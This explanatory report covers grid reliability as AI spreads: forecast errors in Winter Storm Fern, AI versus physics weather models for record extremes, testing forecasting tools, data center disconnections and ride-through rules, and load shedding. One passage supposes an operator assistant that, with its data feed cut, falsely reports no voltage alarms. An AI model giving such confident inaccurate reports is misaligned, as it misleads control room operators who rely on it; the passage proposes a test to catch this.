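PJM's average day-ahead forecast error for January was 1.87 percent at the peak hour, according to Smith and Kimmel (2026) in *System Operations Report*. On the days when PJM forecast much too high, the error reached 7.65 percent. A monthly average is therefore a poor guide to how a forecast will perform in a storm.

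Most of the error on January 27 came from the weather forecast. PJM explained its forecast of 147 GW by starting from the record of 144 GW, set in January 2025. It added about 2 GW for growth in demand and about 2 GW because the forecast temperature was 2°F colder than on the record day, which is about 1 GW per degree. The effective temperature, which allows for wind, was 6°F warmer than forecast. At that rate, the difference accounts for about 6 GW of the 7.3 GW error. Closed schools and offices may explain much of the rest. A better demand model would have corrected little of the error, because it would have used the same wrong temperature.

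Forecasting too high is safer than forecasting too low, but it costs money and uses fuel. PJM had to commit gas plants by 9 a.m. on Friday, January 23, for a period that ran until Tuesday morning. It also held back about 5 GW of oil-fired turbines to save their fuel for the peaks it expected. Over ten days, it paid $805 million in "uplift", which covers plants' costs when market prices do not. Romero Luna blames much of the early commitment on uncertain gas supplies and plants that cannot start in deep cold, so the forecasts caused only part of that expense.

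Texas also used less power than forecast. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) gives increased cloud cover as one reason. *The Renewable IN-FERN-O*, an article in the newsletter Energy Bad Boys that argues against relying on wind and solar, cites EIA figures showing a peak of about 75,000 MW, some 10,000 MW below forecast. Forecast errors can also switch direction within days. PJM (2026) reported demand both above and below its forecasts during a cold spell in December 2025, as temperatures came in both higher and lower than predicted. FERC and NERC's joint review of the 2026 storms credits better preparation with avoiding significant disruptions, and lists load forecasting among the things still to improve.

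### July 2, 2026: a forecast against the reserves

The Pennsylvania radio station WDAD (2026) reported that PJM expected its 2026 summer peak to be about 156,400 MW. By June 27, PJM was forecasting 159,563 MW for July 1 and 162,860 MW for July 2, the latter about 4 percent above its seasonal forecast. In summer 2025, PJM's demand exceeded the 159 GW that NERC had projected for extreme conditions.

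A forecast for July 2 that was 3 percent too low would have missed

0.03 × 162,860 = 4,886 MW

or about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The federal emergency order that let PJM call on data centers' backup generators, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), includes no reserve figure for that day. PJM's reserves during Fern provide a scale. It held an average of 9,981 MW that it could call on within 30 minutes, so a 3 percent error would have used up about half. An error of 6.1 percent would have used all of it, and one of 7.65 percent, the worst figure from January, would have exceeded it by about 2,500 MW.

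PJM's summer outlook allows another rough check. It projected 180,200 MW of available generation, 17,340 MW more than the July 2 forecast. Over the 13 months to January, breakdowns kept an average of 11,106 MW out of service. If the outlook had not already allowed for breakdowns and July 2 was an average day for them, the margin falls to 6,234 MW, and demand 3 percent above the forecast would leave only 1,348 MW. PJM could add 7,800 MW from contracts, import power or reduce exports. Still, the margin was clearly thin, since the Energy Department wrote that conditions that evening nearly compelled PJM to use the backup generators.

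Reserves can also deliver less than their total. PJM called on its fastest reserves four times in January. In three of those events, the plants and customers providing them supplied about as much as expected for the few minutes each event lasted. In the fourth, on January 18, they supplied 1,101 MW of the expected 2,067 MW.

### AI weather models and record-breaking extremes

Because demand forecasts depend heavily on temperature, operators also need to know whether to trust AI weather models. Conventional models calculate the movement of air and heat from physical laws. AI models learn from decades of past weather and produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip. They usually match or beat the physics-based models on average. Researchers have disagreed in 2026 about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather.

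Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 when a place broke its 1979–2017 record for the month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The paper compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European weather center ECMWF. HRES had smaller errors on all three kinds of record at almost every forecast range. The further the weather went past the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it.

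Later papers challenged the comparison. The AI models that Zhang's group tested each give a single value and were trained to minimize squared error, which favors the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a hot air mass has an even chance of reaching a city, which would be 40°C with it and 34°C without it. The model forecasts 37°C, which will not happen in either case. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it can reach 40°C. A test that looks only at days when a record was broken also rewards a model that predicts too many records. Zhang's group anticipated this objection and ran another test on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

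In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. They based the conversion on how the model's forecasts related to the weather that followed, so a model that always forecast too low could still score well if its highest values came on the hottest days. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most useful forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record-level thresholds. But the researchers fitted the correction to the same year they scored, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain. A control room would have to extract that information without knowing the outcomes.

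Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, avoided the problem by testing ensembles, sets of several dozen forecasts showing a range of possible weather. They compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The table shows how often a record temperature was higher than every forecast in the set, leaving a forecaster with no hint of it.

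| Ensemble | Records missed, against ECMWF's analysis | Records missed, against weather stations |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics model | 39–45% | 62–63% |
| Physics model with statistical correction | 9–16% | Not reported |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 50–52% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 50–52% |

In forecasts made three days ahead, records happened 1.48 times as often as the physics ensemble's probabilities implied and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2's implied. The corrected physics ensemble missed few records but predicted about 40 percent too many. Even the AI ensembles missed half of the records measured by thermometers at weather stations.

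The result depends partly on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022, and its widely used historical dataset, ERA5, contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When checked against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their lead, and the physics ensemble did better on some nighttime records. Wessel and colleagues also studied only heat in a single year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution.

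For a summer heat wave, this evidence favors an AI ensemble over an uncorrected physics ensemble. It does not support using a single-value AI forecast to plan for a peak. In winter, the case for keeping a physics model is stronger, because none of these studies tested AI ensembles on record cold or wind.

### How to judge a forecasting tool

The first test is to train the model without some of the worst storms and then have it forecast them. Engineers should withhold whole storms, because withholding random hours would let the model learn about 8 a.m. from 7 a.m. and 9 a.m. on the same day. They should also give it the weather forecasts available at the time. Using the temperatures that actually occurred would make the model look much more accurate than it would have been in use, and would have removed most of the error in the January 27 forecast.

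Even a careful test proves little if it includes only four storms. If a model keeps its error within the limit in all four, and the storms are independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 53 percent

at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Thousands of hourly readings do not change this, because errors within a storm go together. Engineers can supplement the real storms with invented ones. They might make the temperature 6°F colder, remove a quarter of the sensor readings, or mark a weekday as a day when schools are closed, then check whether the forecast moves in a sensible direction by a plausible amount.

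The second safeguard is another forecast made by a different method. In one week of late January, the forecast vendor Enverus had an average day-ahead error of 1.83 percent in PJM, compared with 3.89 percent for PJM's own forecast. Enverus selected that week for its marketing, so this is weak evidence that its model is better in general, but it shows that two forecasts of the same days can differ enough to be useful.

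Like a spare generator, a second forecast is worth less if it shares the weaknesses of the first. Suppose each has a typical error of 3 percent. Averaging the two reduces it to

3 × √((1 + ρ)/2) percent

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the average has an error of 2.1 percent. If ρ is 0.9, it is still 2.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI weather models tended to go wrong on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data. PJM's sum of 144 + 2 + 2 is a good example of a check by hand, and it supported the forecast of 147 GW, but it used the same temperature and so repeated the same mistake. An operator that has one AI demand model and one conventional model should give them different weather forecasts as well.

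When the forecasts differ widely, operators know that at least one is wrong while they can still order more plants to run. This early warning matters most before a winter weekend, when they may have to commit gas plants four days ahead.

Third, the operator should decide in advance how large an error will make staff stop using the tool, and write that limit down, because people under pressure tend to keep using a familiar tool. The limit can be based on reserves. An operator with 9,981 MW of reserves might keep 3,000 MW for the sudden loss of a power plant, which leaves 6,981 MW, or 4.3 percent of a 162,860 MW peak. If the risk is greatest in the evening, staff could switch to the second forecast and order more generation when the first is 3 percent too low at noon. The error could then grow by another 2,100 MW before it used up the margin.

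An operator assistant needs a different test from a forecast. Engineers can replay past disturbances, ask the assistant questions whose answers are in the log, and count the alarms it leaves out. They should then disconnect its data feed and ask it whether there are any voltage alarms. An assistant that answers "no" is dangerous, because the correct answer is that it cannot tell. Since one missed alarm can matter more than many good summaries, the limit for withdrawing an assistant should be much stricter than the limit for withdrawing a forecast.

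Fourth, staff have to rehearse working without the tool. Once a month, a shift can forecast the next day's demand by hand, starting from a past day with similar weather and adjusting for growth and temperature, and compare the result with the model's. The rehearsal should include other software that operators use in an emergency. On December 24, 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, Duke Energy began rotating outages in the Carolinas, and its program for automatically restoring customers' power failed. Staff had to reconnect customers by hand, and many waited longer than planned.

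### The failed alarms of August 2003

The best-known warning about control room software predates AI assistants. On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The joint US-Canadian investigation traced its start to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose alarm software stopped working at 2:14 p.m. because of a hidden bug. The screens showed no error, so to operators the lack of alarms looked the same as an afternoon without problems.

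At 2:32 p.m. a neighboring utility called FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm for it. The main computer that hosted the alarms failed at 2:41, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians received an automatic page and restarted the machines, but they did not tell the operators or check with them that the alarms were working again. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major transmission lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The operators realized that the alarm system had failed at about 3:42. The collapse spread beyond Ohio shortly after 4 p.m.

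The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been able to catch the problem, but its analysis software was also out of action. The software had produced bad results around midday because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst corrected the status but forgot to switch the automatic calculation back on. Investigators concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider blackout, but the operators had no reason to do this because they did not know they had a problem.

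NERC's standards now require transmission operators to have a separate monitor that warns them when their alarm software fails, and to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. An AI assistant that summarizes alarms could stop reading them while the alarm software is still working, so the assistant needs its own monitor, and operators need to keep the raw alarm list on a screen beside it. Control rooms also need rules that require technicians to tell operators at once when they restart anything, and require a check of the software when a neighboring grid operator calls about a missing alarm.

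### Security rules and cloud hosting

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards limit where control room AI can run. They cover equipment whose failure or misuse could harm grid operation within 15 minutes. This includes software that sends instructions to power plants but usually not programs that forecast tomorrow's demand, so a vendor can run those forecasts in the cloud.

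The standards set requirements that are hard to meet in the cloud, although they do not explicitly ban it. Owners must put physical and electronic barriers around the covered equipment, check the background of everyone with access, and keep records of the software on each device. In a cloud data center, a program may move between servers that it shares with other customers, and the provider's employees maintain the machines. A utility can therefore rarely show an auditor which server it used at a given time and who had access to it.

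NERC is revising its cybersecurity rules in stages. Since January 2024, utilities have been able to store sensitive grid information with a cloud provider if they control who can read it. This affects AI assistants because a question typed into a cloud model may include such information. In September 2025, FERC proposed to approve changes to accommodate virtual machines, which share hardware. NERC also started a project in 2023 to write requirements for cloud services, and these could allow control systems to run in the cloud.

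Supporters of cloud hosting argue that large cloud companies have more security staff than a small utility, and that vendors increasingly sell their best products only as cloud services. The main argument for caution is that operators could lose a cloud-hosted control system in a blackout, just as a hospital can lose a cloud tool, and would then have to restart the grid without it. It would make sense to move forecasts and studies to the cloud first, and to require any cloud-hosted control function to have a local copy that works without the internet.

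Updates are another difficulty. *AI in the Control Room*, from the training company HSI, notes that the CIP standards were not written for AI models that keep learning or change often. It suggests that a utility ask who approves each model, how staff check its accuracy against the physics of the grid, and how they track updates. A simple approach is to freeze the model, number each version, and repeat the storm tests before installing a new one. Retraining a forecasting model every night may keep it accurate in normal weather, but nobody will have tested the version running when a storm arrives.

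NERC's published guidance on AI in real-time operations is a 2024 white paper that utilities are not required to follow. It treats AI as support for operators, who remain responsible for decisions. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US energy laboratory formerly called NREL, borrows principles from other dangerous industries, such as deferring to people with expertise and being reluctant to simplify. In a control room, deferring to expertise would mean letting an experienced forecaster overrule the model without first having to justify the decision. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has also issued principles for AI in industrial control systems, which Wills summarizes for plant owners in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*. The principles begin with understanding AI and considering its use before installing it.

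## Keeping data centers connected during a grid fault

Grid operators can test their own AI tools before a storm, but they have little say over the protective equipment in the data centers that run other organizations' AI tools. Owners set this equipment to switch their buildings to batteries and generators when it detects abnormal voltage. Three times in Northern Virginia, many buildings have switched at almost the same moment. The events of July 10, 2024, and February 17, 2025, each removed about 1,500 MW of load from the grid, according to PJM. The event of July 22, 2026, removed about 3,800 MW.

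### Six short circuits in 81 seconds

*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM and Dominion Energy, the utility that runs the local grid. On a 230 kV line just outside a substation, one of a pair of parallel wires pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. Dominion thinks the sleeve overheated because someone had tightened the bolts on a connection incorrectly. The failure caused a short circuit between two of the line's three sets of wires. Relays detected it, and breakers disconnected the line within two to three cycles of the current (33 to 50 milliseconds), as they should.

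The breakers then switched the line back on automatically. Most faults on overhead lines come from lightning or a branch and are gone a moment later, so reclosing usually restores the line. This wire was still broken, so every attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in the voltage nearby. Judging from Dominion's log, there were six short circuits in 81 seconds.

| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
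|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line disconnects, recloses at once and disconnects again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | The breakers at the two ends reclose in turn, and each opens again |
| 7:56:33 | First group of data centers switches to backup power (2,970 MW) |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end makes its last attempt and locks out |
| 7:57:40 | Second group switches to backup power (1,099 MW) |
| 7:57:40–7:58:14 | Capacitor banks at three substations disconnect, lowering the voltage |
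| 7:59:05–7:59:55 | Two reactors switch on, lowering it further |
| 8:06 | PJM's supply and load are back within the permitted balance |

With so much load gone, the lines carried less current and the voltage rose, as it did in Spain in 2025. Lowering it took the same measures Spain needed. Besides the capacitors and reactors, nearby power plants helped by absorbing reactive power, 266 megavars in one of Dominion's examples.

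PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute, and frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. Its operators ordered power plants to reduce output and restored the balance within nine minutes; NERC allows 30. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors detected the voltage disturbance as far away as Chicago.

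The frequency never came close to a dangerous level, but the local effect was much larger. Dominion's zone lost 22 percent of its load at once, dropping from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW. That loss equals roughly 60 percent of the combined maximum demand of the two groups of data centers in Northern Virginia, which is about 6,430 MW.

The two waves total 4,069 MW, but Dominion's zone lost 3,869 MW and PJM as a whole lost 3,779 MW. Neither company has explained the gap. Some of the first wave may have returned before the second left, which would make the sum larger than the net loss. The times also conflict, because PJM's load reached its lowest point at 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave left according to Dominion's log. The total of about 3,800 MW is fairly reliable, since two separate measurements differ by only 90 MW, but the split between the waves is less certain.

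Dominion planned to finish a formal root-cause analysis in September 2026, but no public version seems to have appeared by early December. The analysis may not explain why the data centers disconnected, which is the harder question, because Dominion announced it as part of its findings on the broken line.

### Why the buildings switched over

A server's own power supply stores enough energy for only about 20 milliseconds, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) has to act faster than any person could. In the common static type, electronics measure the voltage continuously and, when it leaves the set range, feed the servers from batteries within a fraction of a cycle. If the problem lasts, the UPS signals the generators to start. When the voltage settles, a static UPS usually returns the building to the grid quickly. Diesel rotary systems keep a heavy wheel spinning to power the servers until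 an engine takes over, and staff typically have to switch the building back to the grid by hand.

These details come from *3 GW Off PJM, Again* in POWER Magazine, by Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services. Savalia also summarizes NERC's review of the July 2024 event, which began much as the 2026 one did. A lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from surges, failed on a 230 kV line. The breakers tried three times from each end to restore the line, producing six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut nearby voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

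NERC found that the data centers' own protection, not the utility's equipment, had disconnected all 1,500 MW. Most of the lasting loss, about 1,260 MW, came on the third voltage dip because of a scheme inside the data centers that counts voltage disturbances. The scheme typically switches a building to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it manually, which took hours.

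Data center engineers count dips because each one uses some battery charge, and three in a minute may mean the grid is about to fail completely. Utility engineers use automatic reclosing for the reason given above. But a utility that tries to reclose three times from each end of a line produces enough dips to trip a counter set to three, and neither group had checked its settings against the other's.

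Counters may also have played a part in 2026. PJM says the second group left because of the high voltage that followed the first group's departure. But Dominion also logged two more faults in the 15 seconds before the second group left, and its slides place the departures during the reclosing attempts. If high voltage was the cause, each group that leaves can cause the next to leave, and the remedy is equipment that tolerates higher voltage for longer. If the extra dips were the cause, the utility and its customers could fix the problem by coordinating their settings. The quick return suggests that fewer counters held buildings on backup than in 2024, or that staff reset them sooner.

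### When protecting the servers endangers the grid

Savalia explains the incentive to switch to batteries: "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything." A hospital whose translation app ran in Northern Virginia on July 22 would probably have noticed nothing. For the app's users, the batteries worked as intended.

The danger comes from thousands of devices with similar settings. Companies copy their designs from one campus to the next, so a voltage dip that disturbs one building disturbs most of its neighbors. Each owner gets the whole benefit of a cautious setting but shares the risk with everyone on the grid. On July 22 the grid had about 100,000 MW of load and plenty of power plants that could reduce output. On a mild spring night, many plants run near their minimum and could not reduce output much. A large enough loss of load could then cascade and cut power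 to the hospital.

The problem is growing. According to Savalia, NERC counted two drops in data center demand of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 alone, and many of more than 100 MW. Planning studies had not predicted the losses that NERC has analyzed in the Eastern and Texas grids since 2022 (NERC, 2026). PJM compares the situation to the early years of wind and solar power, when plants also disconnected during minor disturbances. It approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019, and mandatory standards came later.

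A sensitive setting also puts the data center at some risk. Every switch to backup power relies on equipment that might fail, and in Google's London zone the generators never started. Suppose 80 buildings of about 48 MW each switched over on July 22, and each had the 0.11 percent chance of losing both its generators that the earlier example gave. The chance that at least one building lost both would be

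1 − (1 − 0.0011)^80 ≈ 8 percent

and its customers would lose service unless staff got it back on the grid before the batteries ran out. A building that rides through a 50-millisecond dip does not take this risk.

Staying connected also burdens data centers, which Savalia says would have to share protection settings with grid planners, install recorders, test with the servers running, and let disturbances reach further into the building than current designs allow. Some changes need new software from equipment makers, and others need a redesign that takes years. He thinks some existing equipment cannot ride through faults at all. As an Amazon engineer, he has an interest in how much time the industry gets, but he also argues that data centers should drop the counting schemes now. He asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences so that they and data centers can coordinate.

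Reconnecting data centers also needs planning. If 3,869 MW of demand came back evenly over 30 minutes, PJM's power plants would have to add about 130 MW a minute, which they can manage. If it all came back within a few seconds, the effect on the grid would be like losing several large power plants at once. PJM's fastest reserves might not cover that, since they fell well short in one of January's four events.

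### Ride-through limits in PJM and Texas

A ride-through rule sets how deep and how long a disturbance must be before a customer may disconnect. PJM began writing one after FERC ordered it in June 2026 to show whether its terms of service deal adequately with large loads, including ride-through and how fast those loads raise or lower their demand (Egan and Choi, 2026). The table gives the voltage limits in PJM's September draft, *Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026).

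| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | No requirement |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Always |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

These limits would have required the data centers to stay on the grid in July 2024. The longest dip lasted 0.066 seconds, about a quarter of the 0.25 seconds allowed for the deepest dips, and the highest voltage afterward was 107 percent of normal. The breakers cleared the 2026 faults about as fast. The frequency would not have allowed the sites to disconnect either, because the draft requires them to stay connected indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz.

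If the voltage falls to 70 percent of normal for 0.3 seconds, a site that draws 100 MW may cut its demand in proportion, to 70 MW, but it must be back at 90 MW or more within two seconds after the voltage recovers. Power is voltage times current, so a site that kept drawing the full 100 MW would need 1.43 times its normal current (1/0.7), and the extra current would pull the voltage down further. The draft caps the current at 1.5 times the normal maximum, for half a second at most.

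If the voltage falls to 30 percent for 0.05 seconds, the site may stop drawing power while its batteries carry the servers, but it must return within the same two seconds. Six such dips would use about 12 seconds of battery power, and the batteries can typically supply minutes. A site that uses its batteries briefly and comes straight back therefore avoids much of the conflict between protecting its servers and protecting the grid. The harder cases are moderate dips, when the site must keep drawing power from the grid, and equipment that cannot reconnect until someone switches it back.

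The draft also bans disconnecting just because a certain number of dips has occurred. Equipment that needs a counter must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. That would have just covered the six faults in 82 seconds in 2024 and the six in 81 seconds in 2026. It might not be enough in a thunderstorm that damages two lines within a minute, when hospitals and dispatchers are also likely to be busy. Cooling equipment may stop when the voltage falls below 35 percent, so sites need a way to restart their chillers before the servers overheat.

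Local transmission owners could set stricter limits but not looser ones. The draft tariff would apply to new sites of 50 MW or more 61 days after PJM files it with FERC. Existing sites would get a further year, or a year from the start of operation if that is later, but PJM could give an existing site only 90 days if it was contributing to instability. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that PJM submitted its proposal in November, so the tariff would start applying to new sites in January 2027. PJM may have changed the limits between September and the filing, and FERC could still ask for revisions.

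Texas's Public Utility Commission acted earlier, approving ERCOT's ride-through requirements on July 9, 2026, and they took effect on August 1, according to Savalia. E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers* reports that they cover data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, wrote on November 19 that the first facilities built to the Texas standard were about to start operating, and that firm rules had not slowed development. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells power equipment to data centers, so he benefits from such rules. His argument is plausible, but those facilities had not yet opened, so they had not been tested in a real fault.

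ERCOT also gives data centers a reason to document what their equipment can do. When planners study a new connection and doubt the site's settings, ERCOT advises them to assume that the site disconnects whenever the voltage stays below 75 percent of its normal level for 20 milliseconds, and that it does not reconnect during the simulation. Almost any nearby fault would lower the voltage that far for that long. A site that can prove its equipment performs better gets a more favorable study.

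### Power swings from AI training

Data centers can also disturb the grid while everything in them works normally. Companies train large AI models on many thousands of chips that calculate at the same time, then all pause to exchange results before continuing, so their power use rises and falls together. Inference usually draws steadier power because requests from many users arrive at different times.

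Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each of which draws 1,000 watts while calculating and 400 watts while exchanging results. If each step takes 1.5 seconds, including 0.3 seconds for the exchange, the chips' demand drops from 100 MW to 40 MW and back up 40 times a minute. Random swings from a few such sites would hardly affect a large grid, but generators in distant parts of a grid tend to swing against one another at less than about one cycle per second, and demand that pulses at the same rate can make those swings larger. The demand in this example pulses at 0.67 hertz, close to the frequency of the oscillation that preceded the Iberian blackout, though data centers did not cause that oscillation.

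A training run can also stop all at once, when the chips pause to save their work or a fault ends the job. The grid then loses most of the site's load in seconds, as it would if the site switched to its generators, and the load returns just as suddenly when the run resumes.

| Remedy | What it would take in the example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the chips busy with useless calculations during the exchange | 12 MW on average | Wastes about 105,000 MWh a year |
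| Store energy during the exchange and release it while the chips calculate | About 4 kWh of storage | It must charge and discharge 57,600 times a day, which would wear out most batteries |
| Limit how fast the chips change their power use | New settings | Slows training |

The storage is small because each pause is short. Capacitors can even out the demand by absorbing 48 MW for 0.3 seconds, and they tolerate far more cycles than batteries. They would not help much with a pause of several minutes, when the site would need large batteries or a slow, planned reduction in demand.

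There is much less public evidence on these swings than on disconnections. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives "significant oscillations" within seconds as one reason for NERC's May alert. It does not give their size or location, or identify AI training as the cause. PJM's September draft has no limit on swings in normal operation, although FERC had asked about how quickly large loads change their demand.

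### NERC's alert

NERC's standards do not yet apply to data centers, which are customers of the grid companies that NERC regulates. NERC began with those companies, sending them the strongest of its three kinds of alert on May 4, 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out seven "essential actions" on computational load, its term for the power demand of servers, storage and networking equipment, whether or not they are used for AI.

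| Action | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planners | Collect each site's UPS settings, reconnection times, expected rate of change in demand, and use (such as AI training or inference) |
| 2 | Planners | Work out how much computational load an area can take and which faults could make it disconnect |
| 3 | Planners | Repeat studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use |
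| 4 | Transmission owners | Test new sites, if possible at 10% above and below normal voltage with the servers running |
| 5 | Planners and transmission owners | Prevent ordinary faults from cutting off data centers, and work with customers on better ride-through |
| 6 | Transmission owners | Install recorders that capture how sites behave during faults |
| 7 | Control rooms | Set up direct communication and joint procedures with data centers |

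Companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer its 33 questions by August 3, twelve days after the largest disconnection PJM had experienced. Most of the questions cover how much work each action would take, whether the company already does it and, if not, when it will start. The start dates offered as answers range from 2026 to "Beyond 2028". NERC can penalize a company for not taking the actions only if that breaks an existing standard.

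The fifth action asks companies to make sure that ordinary faults do not interrupt power to computational loads, but it excludes reductions that customers start themselves, which made up all the losses in 2024. For these reductions, the alert only asks transmission owners to work with customers "where possible". The second action does tell planners to include them in their studies, so a company that follows the alert would at least know how much load a fault could remove.

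The alert is more useful on training swings because it requests information on how each site is used. It also treats converting a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine to AI training as a change that needs a new study. However, it requests the expected rate of change in megawatts per minute, and an average over a minute would hide a swing that repeats every 1.5 seconds. The recorders in the sixth action are a better way to find such swings.

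### Registration and the first mandatory standards

To regulate data centers directly, NERC has to register them. Its draft from the spring covered sites of 20 MW or more with a connection of at least 60 kV. On August 19, NERC raised the minimums to 50 MW and 100 kV and created separate registrations for a site's owner and its operator, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). A site can include several buildings and connections, so an owner could not avoid registration by splitting a 60 MW campus into three 20 MW connections of 100 kV or more. The same campus would not have to register if all its connections were below 100 kV. Clusters of smaller data centers would also stay outside the rules, even if they all used the same UPS settings.

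On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, FERC made NERC's voluntary timetable mandatory. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gives NERC until December 31, 2026, to file its first standards for computational loads and the changes to its registration rules, and until March 1, 2027, to file a plan for further standards. NERC had already intended to file by the end of the year, but FERC said it wanted more certainty than voluntary deadlines provide.

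*Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026) lists the new standards as CLO-001, CLO-002 and CLO-003, along with revisions to two existing standards on connecting facilities to the grid. According to Wharton's slides, the drafts were to require transmission owners and local utilities to set connection requirements for computational load sites. They were also to require planners to specify the data they need for their models, including how a site disconnects, rides through a fault and recovers. Planners would then know much more about how a data center will behave in a fault, but the first standards will not change that behavior because they contain no minimum ride-through limits.

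*NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026) reports that the standards passed their final ballot in October and went to NERC's board. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) confirms that the 50 MW and 100 kV limits were still in place. Like PJM, NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November. Texas RE, NERC's regional entity for most of Texas, estimates that FERC will approve the first standards and the registration rules in the first quarter of 2027.

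NERC expects to add the ride-through limits to a standard during 2027. A working group published a draft for comment in July 2026. It sets a minimum for riding through voltage dips and restoring demand afterward, and regions could ask for more where their studies show a need. FERC would also have to approve that standard. Until it takes effect, the limits will depend on where a data center is. Texas already has its own, and MISO, Dominion and the utility American Electric Power have also put forward standards, according to PJM (2026).

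Companies are still connecting new data centers under the old terms, and changing the equipment in a finished building costs more than choosing it before construction. David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, has argued that the rules must be settled before new sites connect. For now, a hospital or call center that buys cloud AI can ask its vendor whether the data center counts voltage dips, whether it returns to the grid automatically, and how long it ran on generators during the last regional disturbance. If someone has to reconnect it manually, the data center could run on diesel for hours after a fault that lasted a twentieth of a second.

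## Deciding who loses power first in a shortage

A data center that disconnects from the grid without warning can disturb it, but in a shortage the grid operator may want data centers to disconnect in an orderly way. Each megawatt they give up is one the operator doesn't have to cut from a neighborhood. The order of cuts matters to hospitals and emergency call centers because they can lose their own power, or lose their AI when the data center that runs it loses power.

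### From appeals to cut circuits

NERC's emergency standard, EOP-011-4, requires each balancing authority (the organization that matches supply and demand in an area, such as PJM or ERCOT) to keep a written plan for shortages that covers public appeals to save power, reductions by customers who have agreed to cut their use, and load shedding. Before requesting the highest alert, level 3, the balancing authority must run every plant that can start in time and use all the reductions it has under contract.

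Operators fill in the details. PJM's list appears in PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), grouped here by alert level.

| Alert level | What PJM does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Calls "pre-emergency" reductions from customers it pays to use less |
| 2 | Calls emergency reductions and voluntary ones, runs power plants at their emergency maximum, and deploys all remaining resources |
| 2 or 3 | Has non-essential load in buildings switched off |
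| 3 | Uses customers' backup generators, lowers the voltage on local lines, and finally orders a "manual load dump" |

In a manual load dump, or load shedding by hand, PJM tells each utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility opens breakers on enough feeders. A feeder is a line that runs from a substation to perhaps one or two thousand customers, so the utility cannot easily disconnect the houses on it and keep power on at the clinic between them. A large data center usually has its own substation, so a utility can disconnect it without cutting power to anyone else.

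NERC's standard EOP-011-4 requires transmission operators to minimize the overlap between the circuits they plan to cut and those that serve critical loads, but it does not rank customers. Apart from natural gas facilities, which NERC added after a disaster in Texas, it leaves the choice of critical loads to utilities and state regulators.

### Critical to life and critical to the grid

Some loads, such as hospitals, water works and homes with ventilators, are critical because people may die without them. Others, such as the compressors that push gas to a power plant, are critical because the grid needs them to make or deliver electricity. Utilities usually know where the hospitals are, but they have found the second group much harder to identify, because a compressor station can look like any other small industrial customer on a bill.

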